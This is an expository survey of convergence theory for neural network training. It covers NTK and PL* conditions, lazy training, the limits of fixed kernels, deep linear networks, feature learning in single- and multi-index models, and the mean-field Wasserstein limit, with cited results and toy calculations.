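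One can verify the condition by bounding the second derivatives of the network's output. If these are small throughout the ball, the gradients that make up the NTK change little, and its smallest eigenvalue stays close to its initial value. In networks with large width m, smooth activations and a linear output layer, the second derivatives are of order 1/√m, so enough width guarantees the condition at any fixed depth.

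However, the NTK does not have to be nearly constant. If the network applies a further nonlinear function to its output, the NTK can change substantially, but the condition still holds as long as that function's slope stays away from zero.

Convexity could not play the same role, even close to a minimum. A network with more weights than samples usually has a continuous, curved set of global minima, whereas the minima of a convex function form a convex set. For the toy network f(x) = awx with the sample x = 1, y = 1, the global minima form the hyperbola aw = 1. The midpoint between any two points on one branch, however close, lies off the curve and has a positive loss. But the smallest eigenvalue of the network's NTK is a² + w², so the PL* condition holds everywhere outside any disc around the saddle at the origin. Liu and colleagues expect that for a network with p weights and n samples,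 the points where the smallest eigenvalue is zero generally form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space. In the toy example p = 2 and n = 1, which leaves only the origin.

The PL* argument needs more weights than samples, so it applies only to the training loss. It therefore doesn't conflict with the result of Safran and colleagues, who found that the same inequality fails arbitrarily close to the global minima of students with extra neurons. They studied the population loss, which in effect has infinitely many samples.

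### Lazy training

The rate comes from the scale of the output as much as from the number of neurons. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a model f with its linear approximation at the starting weights,

f(θ(0)) + ∇f(θ(0))·(θ − θ(0)).

They define lazy training as the case in which gradient descent on the two models follows nearly the same path until it stops. For the squared error, this happens if

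(initial error) × ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than one, where both derivatives are taken at the start. Multiplying the output by a factor α divides this number by α, provided the initial output stays bounded. Almost any differentiable model can therefore be made lazy.

Suppose the toy network's output at x = 1 is αaw, the target is 1, and the weights start at a = 1, w = 0. Gradient flow keeps a² − w² equal to 1. With α = 1, training ends at about a = 1.27, w = 0.79, so both weights change considerably. With α = 100, it ends at about a = 1.00005, w = 0.01, so a is practically constant and the model is nearly linear in w.

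Chizat and colleagues prove linear convergence for any smooth model, whether or not it is a neural network, if its gradients on the training samples are linearly independent at the start, α is large enough and the initial output is small. For two-layer networks with random weights of mean zero, they show that training becomes lazy as the width m grows whenever m·s(m) goes to infinity. This condition holds for s(m) = 1/√m, where the product is √m. With s(m) = 1/m, the product stays at 1, and the network approaches a limit in which the neurons keep moving.

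Chizat and colleagues prove that, for the population loss, lazy gradient flow converges at a linear rate to a local minimum. This minimum may not be global, and its loss may be high, because a finite network has too few weights to correct its errors on all possible inputs.

Their experiments used a teacher with three ReLU neurons. Larger initial weights, which make training lazier, raised the test loss of a student with 50 neurons trained on 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions. They also varied the student's width m. When its output was scaled by 1/√m, the student predicted poorly at large widths, but with 1/m its test error stayed close to zero.

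A guaranteed exponential rate can also be too slow to be useful in practice. On CIFAR-10, a linearised version of the image network VGG-11 reached 61.0 per cent training accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent for the ordinary network. Chizat and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are very small compared with the largest.

### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

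The equation for the training predictions extends to any other input x. For the summed squared error,

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x_j)(y_j − f(x_j)),

where K(x, x_j) is the NTK for the pair x and x_j. If K does not change and the initial output is zero, the trained network is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n). The labels affect only the weights of this sum. This makes the network equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that fits data with functions fixed in advance.

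With a fixed kernel, the function learned from n samples is a weighted sum of n functions, one per sample, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. There are 161,700 parities of three bits out of 100, and any two of them are uncorrelated, so a space with far fewer dimensions cannot be close to most of them. Averaged over all these parities, even the best function in the space accounts for at most a fraction n/161,700 of the target's mean square. With 1,000 samples this is about 0.6 per cent, so the network predicts hardly better than one that always outputs zero. Extra width does not help, because the bound holds for every fixed kernel.

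Gaussian elimination, by contrast, would typically find the parity from the same samples. Huang and Yau also cite several constructions of simple functions that finite networks learn efficiently but regression with the limiting NTK does not.

The convergence theorems still hold for such targets, because they concern only the fit to the samples. A network has to change its features to learn these targets from few samples, and then H no longer stays close to its initial value.

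### Keeping the kernel stable with noise

Closeness to the start is a sufficient condition for a well-conditioned NTK, but not a necessary one. Tsipory and colleagues replace it with a statistical argument based on noise. In their model, the weights follow

dθ = −∇F(θ) dt − (1/β)Λθ dt + √(2/β) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian noise at every step. The inverse temperature β controls the noise, which is weaker for larger β. The matrix Λ is the inverse covariance of the Gaussian distribution from which the weights start. With this penalty, the distribution of the weights has a stationary form proportional to the initial Gaussian density times e^(−βF).

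Such a process obeys a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The distribution of the weights never moves further from the stationary distribution, as measured by a suitable divergence, so it also stays comparable to the initial distribution. An event with probability q at the start therefore has probability at most about q^(1/β) at any later time, up to a constant factor. Individual weights can move far, but a property that almost all random networks have remains likely throughout training.

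Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is too small. If the inputs are well separated, the probability of this event at initialization is at most about e^(−cm/(n log n)) for some constant c. During training the bound becomes e^(−cm/(βn log n)), which is small only if the width m exceeds βn by logarithmic factors.

With the usual scaling of the weights and an input dimension that is not too large, the noise leaves a loss floor of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks, plus a term that becomes negligible if the network is wide enough. To bring the floor below ε, a shallow network needs β of order n/ε and a width of about n²/ε, while a deep network needs β of order n²/ε and a width of about n³/ε. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the width is about 10^8 neurons per layer for the shallow network and 10^11 for the deep one, ignoring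 constants and logarithms.

Some earlier proofs for noiseless training need fewer neurons, so the advance is that the weights no longer have to stay near their initial values. The exponent of the convergence rate also does not depend on β, whereas most other analyses of training with injected noise give rates that can become exponentially slow as the noise weakens.

The method fails if the noise is much stronger, with β growing more slowly than n. In that case, an earlier theorem by Harel and colleagues shows that the gap between training and population loss vanishes as n grows. If the training loss were also low for arbitrary labels, the network would predict random labels on fresh data, which is impossible.

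To reach zero loss, Tsipory and colleagues switch the noise off at a fixed time and continue with gradient flow. For networks with one hidden layer, a width of about n² and an input dimension much smaller than √n, this succeeds with probability approaching one as n grows. The analysis of the gradient flow phase uses the older argument, except that the weights now stay close to their values when the noise was switched off.

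The theorem requires an activation that is zero at the origin and has bounded first and second derivatives. In the last hidden layer, the activation itself must also be bounded. Tanh meets these conditions, and GELU can be used in every hidden layer except the last, but ReLU doesn't qualify.

The exponent in the continuous-time rate is proportional to m/n under the usual scaling, so wider networks appear to train faster. In discrete time, smaller steps would probably offset this speedup, because the eigenvalues of the NTK also grow with m and the step size would have to shrink like 1/m. Wang notes that step sizes in NTK convergence theorems are usually inversely proportional to the width.

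In experiments with a shallow network, the loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. When noise was present, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial directions. This turning suggests that training was not lazy, although the theorem does not rule out lazy training. It does not show that the network learned useful features, since random noise also changes the gradients.

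The argument fails under the 1/m scaling because it would need β to be at least of order nm and m to be at least of order βn, which cannot both hold. Tsipory and colleagues suspect this is a real limit of their method. The method relies on preserving favourable properties of the random initialization, whereas training under the 1/m scaling is supposed to create new features that depend on the labels.

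## Can gradient descent be followed while the network learns features?

Researchers can follow gradient descent while the features change, but so far only in models where a few numbers describe the state of training. In a deep linear network, these numbers are the singular values of the product of the layers. If the target depends on a single direction in the input space, the main number is the overlap between that direction and the learned one. The proofs give explicit numbers of steps or samples, but they require simple data and usually a special initialization or training procedure.

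### Linear networks learn in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations of linear networks for certain starting weights. They assume whitened inputs, whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For two layers, the squared error is then, up to a constant,

½‖W_2W_1 − Φ‖²,

where Φ is the matrix of correlations between the labels and the inputs. The singular value decomposition splits Φ into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the labels, and its singular value s gives the strength of the link.

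If the initial weights line up with these patterns, the modes do not interact. Two numbers then describe each mode, its weight a in the first layer and its weight b in the second:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the toy network f(x) = awx with the target s instead of 1. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u(0)).

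Starting from u(0) = 0.001, modes of strength 10, 1 and 0.1 reach half their final size after about 0.46, 3.5 and 23 time units. When the strongest mode is half learned, the next has only reached 0.0025. The network therefore learns the strongest correlations first, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

Simulations that started from small random weights, where the modes do compete, followed these curves closely but with some delay. A tanh network on the same task did the same, although Saxe and colleagues expect this agreement to depend on the problem.

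With L layers and equal weights in each, the equation for a mode becomes

du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u).

Extra layers speed up the flow but also require a step size proportional to 1/L, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the product u starts at a fixed size, even an extremely deep network needs only a limited number of extra steps. Shamir's exponential training times for random weights arise because u starts exponentially close to zero.

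Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Starting from aligned weights with u(0) = 0.001, the number of training steps levelled off as depth grew. Training time also did not depend on depth when the initial weights were random orthogonal matrices, because their product is orthogonal and its singular values are all 1. With Gaussian matrices of the usual size, training time grew with depth. Their product has a few very large singular values, and most of the others are close to zero.

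### Balanced layers and a linear rate

The equations for a and b show that a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. For matrices, gradient flow keeps the difference

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

constant for every pair of neighbouring layers, whatever the starting weights. If all these differences are zero, the layers are balanced. They then share the same nonzero singular values, which are the L-th roots of those of the product W = W_L ⋯ W_1. A proof can therefore follow the product alone and infer the size of every layer from it.

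Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, used this to prove a linear rate for gradient descent with finite steps at any depth. The inputs are whitened, and no hidden layer may be narrower than both the input and the output. The starting weights must meet two conditions:

- Approximate balancedness: each of the differences above has norm at most c²/(256 L³ ‖Φ‖^(2−2/L)).
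- Deficiency margin: ‖W − Φ‖ is at most σ_min(Φ) − c for some c > 0, where σ_min(Φ) is the smallest singular value of Φ.

The margin guarantees that every matrix at least as close to Φ as the initial product has singular values of at least c. Since the loss never rises, the product always stays that close. Balancedness then keeps the singular values of each layer at about c^(1/L) or more. The gradient for one layer is the error multiplied by all the other layers, so it can vanish only if the error does. For gradient flow with exactly balanced layers, this gives

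‖∇F‖² ≥ 2c^(2−2/L) F,

the kind of bound that NTK proofs obtain from large width. Gradient descent brings the loss below ε after

T = log(F(0)/ε) / (η c^(2−2/L))

steps, if the step size η is at most c^(4−2/L)/(6144 L³ ‖Φ‖^(6−4/L)).

For a fixed margin, this bound grows only polynomially with depth, but its constants are loose. With three layers, one input, one output, Φ = 1 and c = ½, it guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of one million only after about 58 million steps. In an experiment on gas-sensor data, Arora and colleagues found that a three-layer linear network converged within a few hundred steps from a well-chosen starting scale.

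Without balancedness, no fixed step size works for every start. Suppose the toy network f(x) = awx has the target 1 and starts at a = 86.6, w = 0.00866, so the product aw is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.03. With η = 0.1, the first step raises w to 2.17 because a is so large. The product jumps to 188 and the loss to about 17,500, and later steps increase the loss further. Gradient flow would converge from the same point, so the finite steps cause the failure.

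Without the margin, training can fail even with infinitesimal steps. For instance, the product of an even number of equal scalar weights can never reach a negative target. Similarly, suppose L is even, every layer starts as the identity matrix, and Φ is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ. The loss then never falls below λ²/2, even though the layers are perfectly balanced.

The margin is more restrictive for many outputs than for one. With a single output, the product only has to start closer to Φ than zero is, and small random weights achieve this with probability close to one half. With many outputs, the product has to start near Φ. For instance, if Φ is the 100 × 100 identity matrix, the product must start within distance 1 of Φ, while the zero matrix is at distance 10.

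Independent Gaussian weights can meet either condition, but how often they meet both at once remained an open question. Arora and colleagues instead draw the product of the weight matrices at random and split it evenly among the layers. For a network with one output, gradient descent then converges at a linear rate with any chosen probability below one half, provided the input dimension is large enough and the initial scale small enough. On the gas-sensor data, an eight-layer network with ordinary initialisation converged in reasonable time only within a narrow range of initial scales. With balanced initialisation, three- and eight-layer networks converged quickly at almost every scale tried.

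### Two phases in a ReLU network

Nonlinear networks lack such a complete description, so researchers look for a quantity that improves even when the weights are moving the wrong way. Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, found one for a network with d neurons,

f(x) = Σ σ((e_i + w_i)·x),

where σ is the ReLU and e_i is the i-th coordinate direction. A teacher of the same form, with weights w*_i, produces the labels, and the inputs are Gaussian. The matrices formed by the w_i at the start and by the w*_i must have a spectral norm below a small constant. Standard random weights with entries of order 1/√d have a spectral norm of order one, and a small enough multiple of them meets the condition.

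In the first phase, the gradient can point away from the teacher, because the total length of the student's neurons is wrong. Li and Yuan follow the difference in total length,

g = Σ (‖e_i + w*_i‖ − ‖e_i + w_i‖),

which can start at order √d. They show that g shrinks to a small constant within about d² steps, even if the weights are moving away from the teacher's at the time. In the second phase, the negative gradient always has a component towards the teacher,

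⟨−∇F, W* − W⟩ > 0.03 ‖W* − W‖².

With noisy gradients and a suitable step size, the expected squared distance to the teacher after T steps is then at most of order d³ log(T)/T.

The fixed vectors e_i make the problem much easier because they pair each student neuron with a teacher neuron from the start. The student therefore avoids the anti-aligned arrangements in which Safran and Shamir's students got stuck. The weights can still move a total distance of order √d, since small movements of d neurons add up.

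### Extra neurons can slow training down

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study a student network that starts from small random weights and has to learn the direction of a teacher, a single ReLU neuron v. The inputs are Gaussian, and training minimises the population loss. With one student neuron, an earlier theorem gives a linear rate. With m ≥ 2 student neurons, Xu and Du prove that gradient descent still reaches the global minimum, but the loss after T steps falls only like T^(−3). They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow from a random start, so the slow rate is not an artifact of the proof.

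The student's neurons first turn towards v while they are still short. They then grow, and the gap between their combined length and the teacher's closes exponentially. The final phase is slow because the neurons still tilt away from v in opposite directions. Safran and colleagues had shown that such tilts break the usual condition for a linear rate. If two student neurons are v/2 + p and v/2 − p, with p perpendicular to v, their sum is v, so the output is wrong only on inputs that activate exactly one of them. The share of such inputs and the size of the error on them are both proportional to ‖p‖, so the squared error is proportional to ‖p‖³. Its slope is proportional to ‖p‖², so under gradient flow ‖p‖ shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³.

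In place of that condition, Xu and Du prove the weaker bound

‖∇F‖ ≥ C F^(2/3),

where C does not depend on time. This bound implies the T^(−3) rate. Lowering the loss from 10^−6 to 10^−12 then takes about 100 times as long as all the training before it, whereas at a linear rate it would roughly double the total. For teachers with many neurons, extra student neurons can remove spurious minima, so extra width can make the global minimum easier to reach but slow the final approach to it.

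### Finding one hidden direction

When the input has many dimensions, most of the training can go into finding the relevant direction. Suppose the data follow a single-index model with Gaussian inputs x, where the label is φ(v·x) for an unknown unit vector v. The student is a single neuron φ(w·x) with the same φ, and w is also a unit vector. Its population loss depends only on the overlap z = w·v.

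The Hermite polynomials show how. The first three are

h_1(s) = s, h_2(s) = (s² − 1)/√2, h_3(s) = (s³ − 3s)/√6.

For Gaussian inputs, the average of h_j(w·x)h_j(v·x) is z^j, and Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. If φ has Hermite coefficients φ_j, half the mean squared error is therefore

F = Σ φ_j² (1 − z^j).

Gradient flow on the unit sphere gives

dz/dt = (1 − z²) Σ j φ_j² z^(j−1).

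The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient φ_j. While z is small, the term with j = k dominates, so

dz/dt ≈ k φ_k² z^(k−1).

A random unit vector has an overlap of order 1/√d with v, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000. From there, z reaches a fixed size in constant time for k = 1, in time of order log d for k = 2, and in time of order d^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3. The equation for z is the same as for a product of k equal weights leaving the saddle at zero.

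In stochastic gradient descent, each sample also adds a random error of order η to z, and after T steps these errors typically add up to about η√T. This sum must stay below about 1/√d so that it doesn't exceed the initial overlap. The steps also have to cover the required time, so ηT must be at least of order d^((k−2)/2). Both conditions can hold only if T is at least of order d^(k−1).

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, made this argument rigorous for one-pass SGD, which uses each sample once, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. The sample thresholds are d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. With far fewer samples, z stays near zero. When the number of samples exceeds the threshold by a few logarithmic factors and the step size is suitable, z approaches 1.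 For odd k, the start must also have positive overlap, because a negative overlap only drifts towards zero. Half of all random starts meet this condition.

For d = 1,000, the thresholds are about 1,000 samples for k = 1, 6,900 for k = 2, a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4, ignoring constants. A small change to the target can alter k. The function s³ has k = 1, but s³ − 3s has k = 3, because subtracting 3s removes the linear part that gives the first signal.

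Once z has reached a fixed positive value, a number of samples of order d is enough to finish, whatever the exponent. For k ≥ 2, the initial search uses nearly all the data. Even with this slow start, feature learning is far better than lazy training. For the target s³ − 3s with d = 1,000, a fixed kernel given a million samples would capture less than 1 per cent of the mean square of an average target of this form, by the counting argument for fixed kernels.

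The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues applies to SGD with small steps on the unit sphere. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends it to two-layer networks, where standard SGD also needs roughly d^(k−1) iterations for k ≥ 2.

### Getting more out of the labels

With the squared loss, the signal in the first steps is an average of the label y multiplied by a function of the input. Transforming the label first can produce a stronger signal. If y = s³ − 3s with s = v·x, then y is uncorrelated with s, but y³ is correlated with it, since the average of y³s is 324. Cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, which reduces the threshold at d = 1,000 from a million samples to about a thousand.

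*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) defines the generative exponent, q, as the smallest information exponent obtainable by transforming the label. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that q is 2 for every even polynomial and 1 for every other polynomial. Statistical-query algorithms need about d^(q/2) samples, or d if that is larger.

Ordinary training can transform the labels without anyone designing the transformation, for example by using each sample twice. The first step on a sample (x, y) moves w in the direction of x by an amount that depends on y. By the second step on that sample, w·x has shifted by about ηyd times the slope of the activation. With η of order 1/d, this shift is of order 1, and the second gradient becomes a nonlinear function of y. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*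 (2024) shows that two steps on the same large batch can be enough to learn features for which one-pass training needs a number of steps that grows with d.

Changing the loss function has a similar effect. If the network's output starts at zero, the first gradient depends on the label y only through the derivative of the loss. For the squared error this derivative is proportional to y, but for the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, it is a clipped version of y.

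These methods did not reach the d^(q/2) limit for q ≥ 3. Until 2026, the best bound for gradient-based training of a two-layer network was about d^(q−1). In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the d^(q/2) limit for every q, up to logarithmic factors, by combining label transformations with random perturbations of the weights. Averaging over these perturbations smooths the loss surface and improves the signal-to-noise ratio. The table lists their bound next to the one for one-pass SGD, again without constants or extra logarithms.

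| Target φ(s) | k | One-pass SGD, d = 1,000 | q | Chen and colleagues, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10^3 | 1 | 10^3 |
| s² | 2 | 7 × 10^3 | 2 | 10^3 |
| s³ − 3s | 3 | 10^6 | 1 | 10^3 |
| s⁴ − 6s² + 3 | 4 | 10^9 | 2 | 10^3 |
| s² e^(−s²) | 4 | 10^9 | 4 | 10^6 |

In simulations with the last target, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. If v has only r nonzero entries, with r much smaller than √d, a version of the method needs only about r^q samples. However, Chen and colleagues designed the algorithm for this problem, so the result shows what gradients can achieve but doesn't describe standard training.

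### Reusing the whole data set

For even targets such as s², no transformation lowers the exponent below 2, and one-pass SGD needs about d log d samples. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked whether using all the data at every step removes the log d factor. They first trained on the correlation loss, which decreases as the student's output agrees more with the label, and kept w on the unit sphere.

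For s² itself, gradient flow converges to the leading eigenvector of the matrix Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ. The single sample with the largest label contributes an eigenvalue of order d log n, while v contributes one of order n. With far fewer than d log d samples, a few extreme samples determine this eigenvector, and its overlap with v tends to zero.

Truncating s² at large values removes these extreme labels. Full-batch gradient flow then finds a direction with nonzero overlap from about d samples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d samples for the same truncated function. At d = 1,000, the extra factor of log d is about seven. With the squared loss, a small initialization and a large enough constant multiple of d samples, ordinary full-batch gradient descent recovers v exactly in about log d steps. This theorem bounds both samples and steps, but only for a student that is a single neuron with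 the teacher's activation.

*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that even for q = 2, very noisy labels can create a large gap between the number of samples that contain enough information and the number that efficient algorithms need.

### Several hidden directions

If the label depends on a few directions instead of one, learning one direction can make the next easier to find. Take the target x_1 + x_1x_2x_3. Training finds x_1 quickly from the linear term, and then has only two new directions to find from the product x_1x_2x_3. For the target x_1x_2x_3 alone, it has to find all three at once. The leap complexity is the largest number of degrees that training has to gain in a single stage, which is 2 for the first target and 3 for the second. Earlier results for neural networks needed about d^ℓ samples for a target with leap complexity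 ℓ.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced the number of samples needed to nearly d for a large class of polynomials of fixed degree. The computing time is nearly d², about the time it takes to read the data.

Their proof uses the period when the weights are still small and the neurons hardly affect each other. Each gradient step then multiplies a neuron's weight vector by approximately the same matrix,

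(1/n) Σ ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss at output zero on sample i. This matrix has large eigenvalues in the hidden directions and eigenvalues of order √(d/n) from noise elsewhere. Repeated multiplication suppresses the noise, but it also favours the strongest hidden direction over the others. After too many steps, all neurons point the same way and the network has lost the weaker directions.

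Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in the hidden directions, and let T_1 be the number of steps for the first layer. The required number of samples is of order

d log(d) T_1² κ^(2T_1) + κ² d^(1+1/T_1).

This grows like d² when T_1 = 1, as in earlier work. It approaches d when T_1 is of order √(log d), but only at very large d. Ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives about 4 million for one step, 570,000 for two and 4 million for three when d = 1,000 and κ = 2.

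Once the first layer has found the directions, training the output weights on fresh samples is a convex problem. The final error falls roughly like 1/√m + 1/√n, or with a smaller power for some activations, and the required width m grows more slowly than any power of d. The theorem therefore bounds the number of first-layer steps, the number of neurons and the population loss for a finite network that learns features.

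Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the matrix reveals all the hidden directions at once, which excludes targets whose later directions become visible only after the earlier ones. They also redraw the biases between the two stages and start from extremely small weights. They say that a concurrent analysis by Montanari and Wang covers standard gradient descent but guarantees only partial recovery of some directions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, four neurons trained with Adam learned a target with two quadratic directions. When the number of samples needed is written as a power of d, the exponent got closer to 1 as d grew.

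### Assumptions about the data, the target and the start

In a single-index model, the loss reduces to a function of z because the inputs are Gaussian. For other inputs, the loss usually depends on the rest of w too, and a single equation no longer describes training. Linear networks rely on whitened inputs for a similar simplification. When the inputs are correlated, the modes studied by Saxe and colleagues stay separate only if the inputs vary independently along the modes' own input patterns. Saxe and colleagues found this to be approximately true for MNIST.

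Many of the proofs also assume that the student has the right activation from the start. Ben Arous and colleagues show that training can fail otherwise. If the target is s² − 1 and the student is linear, the population loss is constant on the sphere, so its gradient there is zero. In another mismatch, the loss is a constant plus z⁴ − z², and the student quickly learns part of the direction but stops at z = 1/√2, about 0.71. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with an output layer that learns the function φ after the directions are learned.

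None of these theorems covers a network that is both deep and nonlinear. The lower bounds of Goel and colleagues show that the target must be restricted in some way, but not that real data satisfy the restrictions used here. Simon and colleagues therefore treat deep linear networks and models with a few hidden directions as solvable cases, like the harmonic oscillator in physics, with lessons that need testing in other settings.

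Arora and colleagues tested balanced initialisation on a ReLU network with SGD and a classification loss, none of which their theorem covers. The network had hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons, and they trained it on MNIST. Over a range of starting scales, balanced initialisation still made training faster and more stable than independent random weights did.

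## What becomes simpler when the number of neurons is infinite?

With infinitely many neurons, the squared loss is a convex function of the distribution of the neurons' weights, and a single differential equation describes how training changes this distribution. Training can still stop at a distribution that does not minimize the loss, because it can only change each neuron's weights continuously. A theorem from 2018 shows that if the starting weights cover all directions, any limit of training is a global minimum. The theorem does not prove that a limit exists, and it gives no convergence rate or number of neurons that would be enough for a finite network.

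### The network as a distribution of neurons

Under the 1/m scaling, the output of a two-layer network is an average over its neurons. If ρ is the distribution of the neurons' weights (a, w), the output is

f(x) = ∫ aσ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

A network with m neurons is the special case in which ρ puts mass 1/m at each neuron's weights. In the limit of infinite width, ρ can be any distribution, including one with a smooth density.

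The output is linear in ρ. If 30 per cent of the neurons come from one network and 70 per cent from another, the combined output is 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₂. The squared loss is convex in the output, so it is also convex in ρ.

Mixing neurons is different from averaging weights. In the toy network f(x) = awx with the example x = 1, y = 1, averaging the zero-loss weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) raised the loss to ½. If half the neurons have weights (1, 1) and the other half have weights (−1, −1), every neuron outputs 1, so their average output is 1 and the loss is zero.

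Expanding the square shows how the neurons interact. With ω = (a, w) for the weights of one neuron, Mei and colleagues write the population loss, up to a factor of two, as

F(ρ) = ½E[y²] + ∫ V(ω) dρ(ω) + ½ ∫∫ U(ω, ω′) dρ(ω) dρ(ω′),

where V(ω) = −E[y aσ(w·x)] and U(ω, ω′) is the average product of the outputs of two neurons. V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the label, and U is high for two neurons that do the same job. The formula is the energy of a gas of particles that sit in an external field and act on each other in pairs.

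### The velocity of a neuron and the transport equation

The effect of a single neuron on the loss depends on the function

Ψ(ω; ρ) = V(ω) + ∫ U(ω, ω′) dρ(ω′) = E[(f(x) − y) aσ(w·x)].

If Ψ is negative at ω, adding a little mass there lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights is ∇Ψ(ω_i; ρ)/m, which shrinks as the network grows. Theorists therefore multiply the step size by m, so that each neuron moves at the velocity

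dω_i/dt = −∇Ψ(ω_i; ρ).

The other neurons affect this velocity only through ρ. With g(w) = E[(f(x) − y)σ(w·x)], the correlation between the network's error and a neuron with weights w, Ψ equals a·g(w), and the two parts of the velocity are

da/dt = −g(w), dw/dt = −a∇g(w).

To get an equation for ρ, take any smooth function χ of the weights and follow its average over the neurons. By the chain rule,

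d/dt ∫ χ dρ = −∫ ∇χ·∇Ψ dρ,

and integration by parts turns this into the transport equation

∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇Ψ).

This is a conservation law, like the one for fluid density. The mass in a region changes only by what flows across its boundary.

The transport equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which means steepest descent on F when distance measures how far mass has to travel. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average squared distance travelled under the cheapest plan for moving one onto the other. Moving 1 per cent of the neurons by 10 units costs as much as moving all of them by 1. Over a short time τ, steepest descent chooses the distribution ρ′ that minimises

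F(ρ′) + (distance from ρ to ρ′)²/(2τ).

For m neurons that make small moves, the squared distance is the average of ‖ω_i′ − ω_i‖². Setting the derivative with respect to ω_i′ to zero shows that each neuron moves by −τ∇Ψ(ω_i; ρ) to first order in τ, and dividing by τ gives the velocity above. The loss falls according to dF/dt = −∫ ‖∇Ψ‖² dρ, where the integral replaces the squared gradient norm in ordinary gradient flow.

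### Four versions of the limit

Four groups published versions of this limit in April and May 2018. Mei and colleagues derived it for one-pass SGD, with explicit error bounds for finite networks. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, also treated SGD, but without assuming that the network's gradients are bounded. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, used formal arguments from the physics of interacting particles. They point out that a finite network under gradient flow already satisfies the transport equation, so infinite width changes only the starting distribution. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied where gradient flow ends for general smooth convex losses.

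The randomness of SGD disappears in the limit. In Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's version, each step moves each of the m neurons by about 1/m, and one unit of time takes m steps. The random errors of m steps add up to about √m × 1/m = 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Over any fixed time, the distribution of the weights therefore converges to a deterministic one, and any fixed number of neurons become independent, which is called propagation of chaos. In their MNIST experiments, the histograms of the trained output weights were nearly identical for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

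Under the 1/m scaling, the output changes at a rate equal to a kernel applied to the current error, as it does in the lazy, frozen-feature limit of the 1/√m scaling. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden find that this kernel is the average of ∇Φ(x)·∇Φ(x′) over ρ, where Φ(x) = aσ(w·x) and the gradients are with respect to the neuron's weights. The kernel changes as ρ changes during training. This allows the network to learn features, but the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel no longer guarantees a convergence rate, as it would if the kernel were frozen.

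### Using symmetry

A distribution can have symmetries that no finite set of neurons has. Mei and colleagues use this in a classification task with two classes of Gaussian inputs, both with mean zero. The standard deviation of each coordinate is 1 + Δ in one class and 1 − Δ in the other. Rotating the inputs does not change the task. If rotations also leave the starting distribution of the weight vectors unchanged, it stays that way during training, and we only need to track the distribution of the lengths ‖w‖. The transport equation in d dimensions then reduces to an equation in one dimension, which is easy to solve numerically. Its solution closely matched simulations with d = 40 and 800 neurons.

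The same method can also predict that training will fail. Mei and colleagues replaced the increasing activation with one that falls and then rises, keeping all output weights equal to one. With d = 320 and 800 neurons, SGD reached a low loss from one scale of random starting weights and got stuck at a high loss from another. The one-dimensional equation reproduced both outcomes, so extra neurons would not have helped.

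### Why convexity in ρ is not enough

A convex function falls along the straight line from any point to a global minimum. For distributions, the straight line from ρ to ρ* is the mixture (1 − s)ρ + sρ*, with s increasing from 0 to 1. Gradient flow cannot generally follow this line, because doing so would mean removing mass in some places and creating it in others, while neurons have to travel through the space in between. Mei and colleagues give the example of a distribution that stays on two separate regions, so the share of neurons in each can never change.

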